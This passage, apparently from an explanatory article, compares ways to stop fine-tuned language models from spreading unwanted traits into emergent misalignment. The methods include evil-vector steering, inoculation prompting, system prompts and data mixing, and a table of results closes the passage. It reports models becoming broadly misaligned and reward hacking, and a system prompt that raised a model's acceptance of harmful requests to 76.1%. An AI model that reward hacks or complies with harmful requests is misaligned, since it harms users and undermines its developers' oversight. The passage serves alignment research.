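Here h is the model's internal activity, e is a persona vector for evil and α sets the strength. The developer removes the vector after training. As in inoculation, training doesn't have to build malice into the model because the added vector already supplies it. This method gave the lowest average misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, 0.8%. But harmful answers on the training subject also fell, from 35.7% to 22.8%, so the model had learned less of what it was trained to do.

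Training with an evil vector failed badly in RL. Ordinary RL raised a small model's accuracy on school maths from 66.3% to 90.7%. With a weak evil vector, accuracy stayed at 66.0%, and with a stronger one it fell to 38.3%. The vector probably spoiled the answers the model was meant to learn from.

Steering the model away from the bad character can also make it more misaligned. Nadaf describes a 2026 experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensates for the steering. This was a single run, but the result is consistent with the reasoning behind preventive steering.

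These results are good evidence that such directions contribute to emergent misalignment. They are less useful to a developer who wants to teach a style, because the experiments concern malice, and blocking a direction for brevity might well remove the brevity the developer wanted in recipes.

### Giving an instruction instead

A developer can put the style in a system prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. The model's parameters stay the same, so the style cannot spread to another product, and it disappears when the developer deletes the prompt.

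An instruction can still have side effects while it is in use, as Hunter and colleagues' system prompts did. Training a small model to be sarcastic made it seem more like a saboteur, though, while asking it to be sarcastic did not. A system prompt is therefore most likely to avoid side effects when the model treats the style as a performance.

Prompting changes both style and conduct less reliably than fine-tuning. In Marquardt and Brule's tests, a detailed prompt produced a conversational tone much less often than fine-tuning did. Zhao and colleagues found that a system prompt telling Qwen3-4B to accept every harmful request raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 76.1%, while training raised it to 100%. The default behaviour that makes habits spread also seems hard to override with instructions.

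Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation during training usually worked better than corrective instructions given afterwards. To compare the two, they trained models on flawed data without inoculation, then gave them a corrective instruction when using them, such as one asking for a general solution to a coding problem.

It makes sense for the cookery assistant's developer to try a system prompt first. If that doesn't produce the style reliably enough, the developer can fine-tune on examples that include the prompt, mixed with the original model's answers to other questions without the prompt. In Zhao and colleagues' replay experiment, this kept most of a habit where the developer wanted it.

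| Remedy | Assumed cause of spillover | Main evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on the training examples | Training moves the model too far | General misalignment fell from 18.8% to 1.6% | Can block an unusual lesson |
| PPR | Training changes a shared default | Reward hacking fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, with accuracy kept | In SFT, needs a separate training prompt and can hide bad behaviour behind it |
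| Inoculation prompting | The model adopts a trait that nothing else explains | GPT-4.1 learned capitals and almost no Spanish | The trait must be known, and related prompts can restore it |
| Mixing in ordinary answers | The data never shows where a habit should stop | With 5% added, general misalignment fell from 18.8% to 1.0–2.2% | Can leave the behaviour on prompts like the training data, and sometimes weakens the lesson |
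| Removing a persona subspace | Training draws on an existing bad character | Misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0% | The model lost the trained behaviour too |
| Preventive steering | Training builds a bad character into the model | General misalignment fell from 18.8% to 0.8% | Weakens some lessons and ruined learning in RL |
| A system prompt without training | Any change to shared parameters can spread | The parameters stay the same | A less reliable style, 29.4% against 90.8% in one test |
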